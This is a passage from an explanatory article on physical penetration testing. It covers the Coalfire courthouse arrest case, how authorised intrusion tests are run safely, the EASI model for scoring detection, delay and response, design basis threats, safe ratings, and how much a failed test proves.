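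The alarm is more awkward for the testers. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Coalfire "vehemently" denied that the two men had tried to turn it off. But DeMercurio and Wynn told Higgins that in the seconds before it sounded, they had typed in the default code and some easy guesses to see how strong the passcode was. A correct guess would presumably have silenced the alarm and taught the client something useful, but guessing the code is difficult to distinguish from subverting an alarm system.

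None of these clauses seems to have been Leonard's main reason that night. In the footage DeMercurio and Wynn describe, he repeatedly insists that the building is county property. He later testified that he hadn't believed Shirley was a state employee, but the filing cites no recording of him expressing that doubt. The sources also disagree about the phone calls. KrebsOnSecurity repeats a report that one contact on the letter didn't answer and another doubted whether the men had permission for physical intrusions. Shirley and the sergeant both said that Shirley had vouched for them.

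Leonard had a point about the building, because Dallas County owns the courthouse and the sheriff guards it. However, the county has to provide space there for the courts, and courtrooms and the court clerk's office share the building with county departments. Leonard accepted in testimony that the Judicial Branch was a "rent-free tenant". Judges also had some say over security. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from courtrooms and the public areas of courthouses, and a judge chaired a committee of court and county officials that discussed security at the Dallas County courthouse.

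Iowa's trespass statute covers entry without the express permission of the owner, the lessee or whoever is in lawful possession. The courts could plausibly claim to possess their own courtrooms, but a tester has to go through the street door and up the stairs to reach one. A tenant's right to use a shared front door doesn't clearly include the right to authorise strangers to bypass its lock at midnight.

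### The investigation, the order and the lawsuit

The Iowa Supreme Court hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate. The firm reported on 10 October that the contract language was ambiguous and that the courts had managed and supervised the testing poorly, according to the Associated Press (2019). It found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the administrators. It thought the greatest failure was that neither had considered the effect on the counties, which provide courthouse security. It concluded that the courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversee, but that their authority over the rest of a courthouse was unclear. The report doesn't include the police's side because the county attorneys gave the investigators no information.

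On the same day, Chief Justice Mark Cady prohibited testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. He told court administrators to consult local officials about tests and to have a lawyer review every contract. The state court administrator would have to approve each contract personally, with advice from sheriffs and others.

Prosecutors took longer to back down. Burglary in Iowa requires intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft, which would have been hard to prove against two men who had waited for the police. On 29 October the county attorney reduced the charges to trespass. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, replied in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* (2019) that he did "not consider this a 'win'" and that the two men had simply done the job they were hired for. The county attorney dropped the case on 30 January 2020, in a joint statement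 with Coalfire that called for clearer communication. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that a record of the charges would remain in a federal database.

In July 2021 DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff for false arrest, defamation and other wrongs. *Lawsuit over ‘authorized’ courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023) describes the ruling by Stephen Locher, a federal judge whom part of the case reached. Locher was inclined to agree that the Judicial Branch could control access to courthouses, but found it unclear how far it could do so without the sheriff. To win on their constitutional claim, the testers had to show that the arrest violated an already clearly established right. Locher ruled that they couldn't, because the break-in was secret and took place at midnight, and officials disputed who could permit it. He sent the other claims back to the state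 court without deciding them.

On 21 January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. The testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirmed that their work was authorised. The settlement suggests that the county doubted it would win at trial. But a settlement decides no point of law, so the case ended without a ruling on whether Iowa's courts can let someone into a county's courthouse at night.

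In their joint statement, the two men also claim that Iowa has since "enacted restrictions" that severely limit security testing. They name no statute and may mean Cady's order, which, as issued, applies only to the court system. A company in Iowa that owns its premises can still hire people to break in at night, because the trespass statute requires only the owner's express permission. The courts can presumably still pay a tester to follow a clerk through a staff door during opening hours, after consulting the sheriff, but they can't have anyone try that door after closing time.

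This restriction limits what testers can learn. An alarm company could find out during a scheduled daytime visit that an alarm doesn't call the police. It would be less likely to discover that deputies would have trouble opening the doors with their own key cards, as happened when they reached the courthouse in Adel.

### What would have prevented the arrest?

In their interview with Higgins, the testers advised recording planning calls and having lawyers check the contract. A recording of the two-hour call would have helped them dispute the administrators' later denial that they had expected a break-in. It probably wouldn't have kept anyone out of jail, because Leonard objected that night that the state had no right to permit the test. A clearer clause about midnight entry, signed by the same three court employees, wouldn't have resolved that objection.

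A signature from someone more senior in the courts might not have helped either. More phone numbers would have made little difference, since Shirley answered his phone and vouched for the testers. Leonard himself spoke to Shirley at 1:46, after ordering the arrest, and didn't change his mind.

A different phone number might still have helped. Leonard testified that he finally accepted the testers' story between seven and eight that morning, after calls with Christopher Patterson, a district court administrator he already knew and trusted. A letter of authorisation is more useful if the local police would recognise at least one of its contacts, because they have no particular reason to believe a stranger whose number they got from a suspected burglar. But Patterson could have vouched only for the people involved, and he had no more power than Shirley to consent for the county.

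The county's signature would have removed the objection. Chris Nickerson, the founder of another security firm, argued in remarks quoted by KrebsOnSecurity that testing firms should teach their clients about such pitfalls and ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. Coalfire had some reason to ask, because the courts had told it in 2015 that they didn't control the courthouses, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, though they may not have repeated this in 2019. Two of the buildings on the list of addresses also had a county's name on them, which a lawyer might well have questioned.

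This signature needn't have made the test less realistic. A member of the county's governing board could have signed and kept the test secret, since board members don't respond to alarms. The board might also have refused, as a building's owner is usually entitled to do. Without a test in Adel, the courts would have suffered a real loss, because their records are in the building.

It is harder to decide whether to tell the police. Leonard told the senators that the night "could have ended very poorly", with deputies under investigation for killing two people. The sheriff of Polk County said that his deputies would normally respond to an alarm by going inside and assuming that a crime was in progress. But the courts wanted to know how the police would respond, and deputies who expect a tester won't behave as they would towards a burglar. In Above the Law, DeTrani recommends preparing the police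 and building security for a test, but she also quotes a colleague who would keep the actual date from the security staff.

McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that in future Coalfire would probably insist on informing the police before it tested public bodies. It matters a good deal which officers are told. By the time Leonard arrived, his deputies had already answered the alarm, met the intruders, checked their story and decided to let them go. If Leonard alone had known about the test, the courts would have learned almost as much from it, provided he didn't quietly put extra deputies on duty that week. There is some risk of this, because a sheriff who guards a building has an interest in how the test turns out.

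Telling only the sheriff would have done little for the testers' safety, however. They were in danger during the ten minutes before they came down the stairs, when the armed officers outside had good reason to take them for burglars. The testers reduced the danger by shouting who they were and keeping their hands in view. A dispatcher who knew about the test could have reduced it further by sending the deputies as usual, then telling them about the test over the radio as they reached the door. The courts would then have learned how quickly the deputies came, but not how they would deal with an intruder inside.

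## How is a physical intrusion test carried out and scored?

Suppose an examination board keeps next summer's papers in a safe at a depot. An intruder has to get past a fence, an outer door, an inner door and the safe. Nobody works there at night, and a security firm sends a patrol when an alarm sounds. The board worries that someone will break in, photograph the papers and sell them. It owns the depot, so it can authorise a test without a landlord's signature, and it hires two testers to leave a yellow card on top of the safe. The rules of engagement forbid them to open the safe, because the board would have to write new exams if a stranger handled the papers.

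### From public records to the safe

*Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework* cites a survey of seven testing methods that shared five phases: reconnaissance, planning, penetration, escape and documentation. Reconnaissance usually starts with desk research. The testers find the depot's floor plan in an old planning application, and a photograph of a staff party in which several people are still wearing their badges. Nobody at the depot could have noticed this research, so it shows the board what an outsider can find out but tells it nothing about its guards.

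The testers then visit the site. Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test, Part 5* (2018) describes one of the security firm's own jobs. On the first morning, the tester sat in the client's car park and noted what employees wore, where they carried their badges and which entrance they used. The badges could be seen more closely from a Starbucks across the street. At the depot, the testers see that contractors come and go all day and that the outer door doesn't always close behind the last person to leave.

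The testers now have to choose a route. They could *tailgate* (follow an employee through a door before it shuts), use a *pretext* (a false reason for being there), or rely on the badly fitted door. Someone who wanted to sell exam papers might try any of these, so the testers plan one attempt by day and another by night.

On Tuesday morning one of the testers tells the receptionist that he has come to inspect the sprinklers. She asks who sent him, phones the facilities manager and turns him away. The report should describe this in as much detail as a successful entry, because the board needs to know which defences to keep. *Tales From the Road*, the testing firm DirectDefense's account of its own work, mentions a consultant who asked several times to be let in and was refused.

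Other receptionists are less careful. A tester for Secure Ideas (2013) walked past a front desk as if he were coming back from lunch. The man behind it glanced at his face and his fake badge, then went back to his computer. The tester didn't know where to go next, so he wandered around the office and sat on a couch pretending to check his phone. Then he walked up to an unattended laptop and told a nearby employee that he was from IT. Anyone who saw him on the couch could have asked whom he was visiting, so the client still had several chances to catch him after he passed the front desk.

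Stories like these don't show how often deception works, because the firms choose which ones to tell. *Stealing for science* (2012) describes a better source, an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to thirty randomly selected staff members, supposedly for a user survey, and asked students to steal them. The students succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts. They found unlocked doors, told cover stories to cleaners and caretakers, and posed as technicians. A university is easier to walk around than an exam depot, but the students were amateurs, so the 50% rate may not apply to professionals at a guarded site. It is still much lower than Zenko's claim that testers "never fail" would imply.

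On Thursday night the two testers climb the depot's fence and get through the outer door in about a minute and the inner door in two. They put the card on the safe and photograph it next to the serial number. They wait ten minutes, but no patrol comes. The board's contact will collect the card herself in the morning, so nobody has to rely on the testers' account.

The board also wants to know how fast the patrol responds, so one tester sets off the safe's alarm, as the rules allow, and both go and stand under a light in the yard. The patrol arrives four minutes after the alarm. The guards question them, call a number from their own firm's files and let them go. At the debriefing the following week, the testers go through both attempts with the guards and the depot's staff, and tell the receptionist that she stopped them.

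### Keeping people safe

Armed guards who answer an alarm may mistake a tester for a burglar, as the deputies in Adel could have done, so testers carry nothing that looks like a weapon. When a guard challenges them, they stand still with their hands in view, say that this is an authorised test, and wait for the guard's permission before reaching for their letter of authorisation. They don't run, even though a real intruder might, because someone could be shot.

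If the control team thinks a covert entry is too dangerous, it can have someone accompany the tester. Sophos' *Physical Security Testing* (2025), a description of the firm's service, lists "escorted" and "covert" versions. An escorted tester can still find a badly fitted door, but the client won't learn whether a guard would have noticed a stranger using it.

The testers and the control team also agree on a code word that ends the test. It should be one that nobody would say by accident or as part of a role, which rules out "stop" and "help". Once anyone says it, the testers drop their cover stories and stay where they are. A guard who doesn't know about the test won't recognise the word, so someone on the control team must be able to reach the guards at once and explain.

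Bystanders haven't agreed to take part in the test. A driver who sees two people climbing a fence may call the police or try to stop them himself. If he tries to stop them, the testers should surrender as they would to a guard. They also shouldn't block a fire exit or cause an evacuation, because people can get hurt on the stairs.

A physical intrusion test is most likely to harm the employees whom the testers deceive. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that a badly run test can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and may lead to a lawsuit. They want tests to be realistic, respectful, reliable, repeatable and reportable. Realism and respect are hard to combine, because a real thief might well trick a caretaker by telling him that his daughter has had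 an accident. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, deal with this by collecting ethical principles from the research literature and discarding any technique that breaks them. This leaves some real attacks untested, but frightening a caretaker would reveal little, since frightened people can be expected to open doors.

The report should usually leave out the name of the employee who let the testers in, though a manager may want it so that they can retrain or dismiss that person. If the organisation sacks someone for holding a door open, the next person who does so will have a good reason not to report it, and the organisation will find out about a real intruder later. It can instead train everyone who works at that door.

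### Detection, delay and response

The board now knows that two people can reach its safe, but not whether to buy a better door or pay for a faster patrol. To decide, it needs a way to score the whole defence. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, developed the best-known method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), for sites that hold nuclear material. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presents it as a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* includes it as an appendix, *EASI Model*, and Sandia was still teaching the measures behind it in 2020, in Osborn's lecture *Physical Security Modeling*.

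The model describes how a defence affects an intruder on one particular path. *Detection* means that the defenders notice the intruder and recognise the alarm as real. *Delay* is the time a barrier adds to the intruder's progress. *Response* is the arrival of enough guards to stop the attack. The *response time* runs from the first signal to that arrival, including the time someone spends looking at a screen and deciding whether the signal is real.

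An alarm is useful only if the remaining barriers delay the intruder for longer than responders take to arrive. For example, on 19 October 2025 thieves at the Louvre reached a riverside balcony with a lifting platform, cut through a glass door and took crown jewels. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Noël Corbin, who led the culture ministry's inquiry, testified under oath that the alarm on the glass door worked within two seconds and those on the display cases instantly. But the glass held for only a few seconds, and the police went to the wrong entrance and passed the thieves, who were leaving.

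Corbin estimated that another thirty seconds could have prevented the escape, and the museum could have gained them in several ways. A camera filmed the thieves setting up, but nobody watched the footage in time because the control room had too few screens. Stronger glass would have delayed the thieves longer, and the police would have come sooner if someone had told them where the break-in was. According to *Louvre thieves escaped with 30 seconds to spare, probe reveals* (Plowright, 2025), an earlier audit by the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had also warned the museum that a thief could reach that balcony with an extendable ladder.

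Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), material from a training course, turns the principle into a number. The analyst starts at the target and works outwards, adding up the delays until they exceed the response time. The last place on the intruder's path where an alarm would still be early enough is the *critical detection point*. The *probability of interruption* is the chance that at least one alarm up to and including that point works:

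P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ is the chance of detection at the first barrier and pₖ is the chance at the critical detection point. Each bracketed term is the chance that one alarm fails, so their product is the chance that all the alarms fail.

Each p, the chance of detection, is the product of the chances that the intruder triggers the sensor, the signal reaches the person on duty, and that person believes it. If those chances are 95%, 99% and 85%, p is about 80%. A site with excellent sensors can therefore score badly if its guards have got used to false alarms.

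### Scoring the depot

The board's security consultant estimates the following figures for the depot. She assumes that an alarm sounds as soon as the intruder starts trying to get through a barrier, and that the alarms work or fail independently of one another.

| Barrier | Chance of detection | Delay | Delay still ahead when the intruder starts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 30 s | 300 s |
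| Outer door | 0.8 | 60 s | 270 s |
| Inner door | 0.6 | 120 s | 210 s |
| Safe | 0.9 | 90 s | 90 s |

On Thursday the patrol took 240 seconds to arrive. An alarm at the fence or the outer door would bring the patrol in time, because the intruder would still need 300 or 270 seconds, respectively, to finish. An alarm at the inner door would bring it 30 seconds too late. The chance that the fence and outer-door alarms both fail is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption is 0.90.

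The testers had passed three alarms and nobody had come. By the consultant's figures, all three should fail together on only one night in 25 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04). This made her suspect the figures, but she couldn't tell from one night which was wrong. She had someone open the outer door ten times with its alarm switched on, and the alarm worked only twice. Replacing her figure of 0.8 for that alarm with 0.2 raises the chance that both useful alarms fail to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and lowers the probability of interruption to 0.60.

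| Response time | Alarms that come early enough | Interruption, as estimated | Interruption, with the outer-door alarm at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 s | Fence, outer door, inner door | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 240 s | Fence, outer door | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 280 s | Fence | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The safe has the best alarm on the site, but that alarm makes no difference in any row, because an intruder who has reached the safe needs only 90 more seconds. If the patrol takes 280 seconds, the faulty alarm makes no difference either, because even a perfect alarm on the outer door would go off too late for the patrol to stop the intruder.

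A small change in response time can matter a great deal. If the patrol takes 40 seconds longer than it did on Thursday, perhaps because of Saturday-night traffic, the original 0.90 drops to 0.50. Sandia National Laboratories therefore advises analysts to use a time that the guards can reliably meet. That time is normally longer than their average, and one quick arrival on a quiet night isn't enough to establish it.

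The board can also use the model to compare repairs. Fixing the outer-door alarm would bring the figure back to 0.90. If the board instead bought a safe that took 40 seconds longer to open, an alarm at the inner door would come in time, and the figure would rise from 0.60 to 0.84 even with the outer-door alarm still faulty. A fence that took 40 seconds longer to climb would not change the figure, because the intruder would spend the extra time before reaching the outer door, and the fence's own alarm already comes early enough.

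These figures are less precise than they look. At the 95% confidence level, two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, which would put the probability of interruption between 0.51 and 0.78. The consultant can be confident that 0.90 was too high, but not that 0.60 is right. *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* (2014), from Japan's atomic energy agency, describes a version of EASI that replaces single values with ranges. Its developers ran it 5,000 times on an imaginary nuclear site with ten barriers and got a spread of results.

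The assumption about when alarms sound matters just as much. If the depot's alarms sounded only after the intruder had got through each barrier, the outer-door alarm would leave 210 seconds, which is less than the patrol needs. The original estimate would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 with the same equipment. Sandia's teaching example makes this more cautious assumption.

### When the guards arrive

Interruption means only that the guards arrive in time, and they may still lose, for instance if two of them meet six intruders. The model includes a *probability of neutralisation*, the chance that guards who have interrupted an attack then stop it by capturing, killing or driving off the intruders. The effectiveness of the defence is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation. If the depot's patrol would win eight encounters in ten, the board's original estimate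 becomes 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the figure after the alarm test becomes 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if both describe the same attack. Sandia National Laboratories uses separately calculated values in its course to save time, but calls this method "now-discredited", presumably because the two probabilities depend on each other. A patrol that arrives with five seconds to spare may have to fight at the open safe, while one that arrives two minutes earlier can wait at the door. Nuclear sites in the United States instead work through detailed attack scenarios, using simulations and large exercises with armed mock attackers.

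### What the calculation misses

The depot's score applies to one path. An intruder who came through the roof would avoid the alarms after the fence and perhaps both doors, so the consultant has to repeat the calculation for every plausible way in. The lowest result is the score for the site, because she has to assume that a competent intruder will find that path. Such an intruder will also move quietly until the critical detection point, then hurry without worrying about noise, because the guards can no longer arrive in time.

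The formula also assumes that the alarms fail independently. In practice, one power cut may disable them all, or one tired guard may ignore every signal. If the fence alarm worked only on nights when the outer-door alarm also worked, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.80 instead of 0.90. An attacker can also cause such a failure deliberately. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) noted that separate assessments of physical and computer security had missed combined attacks, such as hackers disabling a sensor before anyone approaches the fence.

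Insiders don't fit the model well either. A clerk who has a key to the storeroom and knows the safe's combination faces almost no delay, and nobody finds it odd when she opens the door. The Sandia course analyses insiders separately, with worksheets, because they may have the knowledge, access or authority to bypass parts of the defence.

The basic calculation has no separate term for deception, so the analyst has to express it as a chance of detection. In one of the course's examples, intruders break through a fence and an outer door on their way to sabotage a pump, and the probability of interruption is 0.64. If they use a stolen pass at the outer door instead, the probability rises to 0.91, because the example assumes that the check there catches a stolen pass nine times in ten. If the guard is more like the receptionist who glanced at the fake badge, and catches one in ten, the probability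 falls to 0.19. Testers can find out which figure is closer only by sending people to that door with passes that aren't theirs.

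## Why test a defence with the attacks it is meant to repel?

The exam board's two testers climbed a fence, got through two doors and told a receptionist a story about sprinklers. They didn't bring a power saw, and neither had worked at the depot. The test is therefore evidence about intruders much like them. The board needs a further argument to draw conclusions about a gang with cutting tools or a former clerk who remembers the safe's combination.

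A test with one group of attackers sometimes makes it easy to predict how another would do. If teenagers can get into a building, professional burglars can too, and if professionals fail, teenagers would almost certainly fail. But a building that keeps out teenagers may not keep out professionals. An organisation that has just passed a test is tempted to believe that it would keep out anyone.

Attackers are hard to rank on a single scale. A former clerk may be hopeless with tools, while a gang may not know which building holds the safe. A laboratory can measure how fast a saw cuts steel and calculate how long a thicker door would last, but nobody can calculate how a receptionist who turned away a sprinkler inspector would treat a man in a police uniform.

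The board should describe the attacker before the test starts. If it waits until afterwards, it can tailor the description to an attacker the defence has just stopped. Nuclear regulators, large banks and makers of safes each have their own way of defining the attacker in advance.

### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, uses a *design basis threat*, the official description of the attacker that a protected site must defeat. The NRC says this has been part of the regulations since 1979. Engineers treat floods and earthquakes similarly, choosing the worst one a plant has to survive and designing for it.

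One such threat is sabotage that would release radiation and the other is the theft of nuclear material, but the attackers in both are almost identical. *Purpose and scope*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes them as well trained and willing to kill or be killed. Most of their other attributes fairly directly affect how to test a site against them.

| What the regulation lists | What a matching test would need |
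|---|---|
| Several groups that attack through separate entrances | A second attack while the guards are busy with the first |
| An insider who opens doors, disables alarms or supplies information | A tester with a valid pass, or an alarm that stays silent |
| Enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters | Plans of the site for the testers |
| Automatic weapons with silencers, and explosives | Simulated weapons, and agreed rules about what they would destroy |
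| Bombs in land vehicles or boats | Separate analysis of the barriers, because nobody can set off a bomb at a working reactor |
| A cyber attack | A test of the site's computers as well as its fences |

The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC has good reason to keep these details secret, since an attacker who knew them could bring one more person or a bigger truck. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell how hard a test was when a plant passes it.

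Each plant builds its own defensive strategy around the threat, as the NRC (2007) explained when it last rewrote the description. The idea also works for ordinary buildings. Designing Buildings' *Design basis threat* quotes a 2017 British standard that defines the term for any facility as the attributes of a credible threat. For the county records office, the threat might be one private investigator with three weeks, £5,000 and no inside help.

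The NRC tests whether a nuclear plant could defeat its design basis threat by staging *force-on-force exercises*, in which mock attackers fight the plant's guards with simulated weapons. In April 2026, its commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026). After that, each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC observes.

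In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, called the replacement a "stage-managed event" like professional wrestling. The comparison may be unfair to the people who will run the exercises, but he is right about the conflict of interest, because a plant that might have to hire more guards after a bad result will also run the attack. An NRC observer can check whether the mock attackers have the right number of people and weapons, but will find it harder to check whether they tried their hardest to win.

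### Tools and minutes

A manufacturer can't know who will attack its safes, so a laboratory attacks a sample with a fixed set of tools for a fixed time. The main American standard is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL, 2011; reaffirmed 2020). A TL-15 safe must resist tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. TR means the testers also use a cutting torch, and TX adds explosives. The highest class UL (2009) lists is TXTL-60X6.

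The X6 is easy to overlook. It means that the testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door and front face, whereas in the basic classes they attack only the door and front face. If a shopkeeper stands a TL-30 safe against a thin wall, a burglar could cut in from the empty shop next door through the back of the safe, which the laboratory never tested.

According to the retailer Dean Safe, the minutes in a safe's rating count only the time a tool is working on the safe, so the clock stops while testers change a broken drill bit. Another seller, Safe and Vault Store, says a real burglary therefore takes far longer than the rating suggests. Both firms want to sell safes, but their reasoning is sound, because burglars also lose time replacing broken bits.

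The British standard LPS 1175 covers a wider range of products, including other parts of buildings and free-standing barriers. The certifier, LPCB, developed it with the government, insurers and police. According to Security Magazine, until 2019 it had a single scale on which better tools always went with longer times. Issue 8 rated the two separately. In *LPS 1175* (2024), a letter from A to H stands for the tool kit and the number of attackers, and a number from 1 to 20 gives the minimum delay in minutes.

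This change lets buyers match a product to an attack more closely. Some robbers bring a sledgehammer but leave within a few minutes. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, points out that a shop wanting a product rated against such tools previously had to buy one that resisted them for at least ten minutes, but can now ask for D1, D3 or D5.

Under the European standard EN 1627, whose 2021 edition covers doors, windows and shutters, testers still get more tools and more time at higher resistance classes. A door in class RC 2 must resist simple tools such as screwdrivers and wedges for three minutes. In class RC 3, the testers also have a crowbar, and the door must resist them for five minutes.

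These ratings can supply the delays that the depot's consultant had to estimate. She thought the inner door would last 120 seconds. If the board replaces it with one rated C5, an intruder with tool kit C will need at least 300 seconds to get through, which would raise the probability of interruption from 0.60 to 0.84, as a slower safe would. But the rating doesn't show how long the door will resist better tools. If an intruder uses them to cut through it in 120 seconds, the probability is 0.60 again.

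Buyers can also combine ratings. City Security Magazine's *An effective response to risk diversity* gives the example of three layers rated F1, F3 and F10, which together provide 14 minutes of delay against tool kit F. As at the depot, only the delay after an alarm helps the guards, so they would have 10 minutes if the only alarm were on the innermost layer. All these figures depend on the doors being locked, but the depot's outer door doesn't always close.

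### Copying a known group

Ratings in minutes are of little use against criminals who attack by email. For computer networks, the tester can instead start from *threat intelligence*, which is information about who attacks organisations like the one being tested and how. The criminal group Carbanak, for example, began attacking banks in about 2013. It sent employees infected attachments, watched their screens to learn how they moved money, and then made transfers or had cash machines dispense notes to a waiting accomplice.

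A red team can follow the same steps, and the bank can find out which ones its staff would notice. The American non-profit MITRE publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK that lists methods seen in real intrusions and the groups that have used them, so testers don't have to rely on their memory of news reports. The tests that EU law requires of large banks also start from threat intelligence.

This approach is good at stopping testers from inventing an attacker who shares their skills. It also makes the result easier to explain to a board of directors, who may not care about an abstract weakness but will probably care that a gang has already robbed other banks this way. However, the catalogue can include only intrusions that somebody noticed, so it is likely to omit the most careful groups or record only their mistakes.

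### How much should the attacker know?

A description of the attacker must also include what they know about the defence. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to capture the system without causing any trouble. *Kerckhoffs's principle*, as people now call it, is that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed it as "the enemy knows the system".

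An army that gives the same cipher to thousands of soldiers has to expect that one of them will lose or sell it. The army can replace a stolen key the same day, but it may need years to design a new cipher and train everyone to use it.

At the depot, the safe's combination is the key. The floor plan, the safe's model and the alarm positions are the design, and the board can't keep them secret for long. The floor plan is already in a public planning application, and every former employee knows roughly where the alarms are. The board should therefore give the testers everything except the combination. A patrol that always passes at 2 a.m. is also part of the design, because anyone can learn its habits by watching from a parked car. If the guards pick new times at random each night, those times work more like a key.

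Kerckhoffs's principle allows the board to keep its alarm plans secret. Secrecy may well slow an intruder down or put off a lazy one. But the delay is hard to measure, and the board may not notice when the secret gets out. The board could have testers attempt one break-in without the plans and another with them. If only the second succeeds, the depot may be relying on secrecy, though the board would need more than two attempts to be sure.

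The design basis threat assumes that attackers know which equipment to reach and have help from inside. Similarly, laboratories that rate doors generally let testers study the drawings first, so that they can use the test time to attack the weakest part.

### How much does a pass prove?

For decades, Joseph Bramah's London locksmith firm displayed a lock in its window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked it after about fifty hours of work over sixteen days. The decades without a winner had been weak evidence that the lock was secure, because few people with Hobbs's skill had tried. It was still a good lock, since no burglar would have fifty hours to work on a shop's front door undisturbed.

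An invented example shows how much the tester's skill matters. Suppose 100 depots have weak defences, 100 have strong ones, and nobody can tell them apart by looking. An unskilled tester gets into 20% of the weak depots and none of the strong ones. A skilled tester gets into 90% of the weak depots and 10% of the strong ones.

| | Feeble tester | Capable tester |
|---|---|---|
| Weak depots entered | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
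| Strong depots entered | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Depots that pass | 180 | 100 |
| Weak depots among those that pass | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that a depot that passed is weak | 44% | 10% |

Before any test, each depot has a 50% chance of being weak. If it keeps out the feeble tester, that chance falls only to 44%, so the owner has paid for a test and learned almost nothing. If it keeps out the capable tester, the chance falls to 10%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answers directly:

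P(weak | pass) = P(weak) × P(pass | weak) ÷ P(pass)

For the feeble tester this is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44, and for the capable one it is 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10.

The owner learns more when a feeble tester gets in than when a capable one does. A feeble tester never beats a strong defence, so his success proves that the depot is weak, while a capable tester's success leaves a 10% chance that it is strong. Eligible Receiver was informative in this way because its team got into the Pentagon's computers with shop-bought laptops. It therefore often makes sense to start with a cheap test, because if the tester gets in, the owner can begin repairs without paying for a better test.

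The owner can make up for a less capable tester by sending him many times, but only if each attempt is independent of the others. On these figures, ten passes in a row would then bring the chance of weakness down to just under 10%, about the same as one pass against the capable tester. But a tester who can't pick a certain lock on Monday probably can't pick it on Tuesday either, in which case the owner learns hardly more from ten visits than from one.

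In practice nobody knows a tester's success rates so precisely. The board could estimate them by planting a few weaknesses, such as a spare key under a flowerpot or a window that doesn't lock, and checking how many the testers find. If the testers miss most of these weaknesses, a pass shouldn't reassure the board.

### Counting failed attacks

Testers sometimes make many attempts at the same defence and fail every time. It would be wrong to conclude that the attack never works, but the number of failures does limit how often it can work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at the 95% confidence level:

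p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the true success rate were above 26%, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 26% also depends on what the owner had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. When all n attempts fail and n is more than about thirty, 3 divided by n is a good approximation of the corresponding upper limit.

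Most organisations can afford only one red-team exercise, so the first row matters most to them. If they go by the count alone, one failed attempt is compatible with an attack that works 95% of the time. They can learn more from a single exercise only if they have another reason to think that the testers would have beaten a weak defence. For a nuclear plant that won three annual exercises, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be 63% if each exercise were an independent trial. US regulations require these plants to defend themselves with "high assurance" but attach no percentage to the term, so nobody can check whether a given number of exercises is enough.

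A more serious problem with the bound is that a real attacker doesn't choose a method at random. Suppose there are fifty ways into the depot. Forty-nine of them never work, and the fiftieth, posing as the courier who collects the papers, works 90% of the time. A tester who picks a method at random for each attempt succeeds 1.8% of the time (0.9 ÷ 50). She has a 58% chance of failing thirty times in a row and reporting a bound of 9.5%.

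Her bound is correct, because the average success rate is below 9.5%. But a thief who has watched the courier come and go will use the fiftieth method and succeed nine times in ten. The bound limits the average over the methods the tester drew from, whereas the board needs to know the success rate of the best method an attacker could choose.

More attempts help only up to a point. After 300 random attempts, the tester would almost certainly have tried the courier's uniform and got in. With a thousand methods to choose from instead of fifty, she would still have a 76% chance of missing the one that works. If she had never thought of the courier's uniform, she would not have tried it however many attempts she made. To get an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate of the best of the fifty methods, she would have to try each one thirty times, or 1,500 attempts in all.

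A determined attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker can make a hundred without being caught, the chance that at least one works is 63%. This matters less at a depot, where a failed burglar may go to prison, than on a computer network, where a failed password guess usually has no consequences for the attacker.

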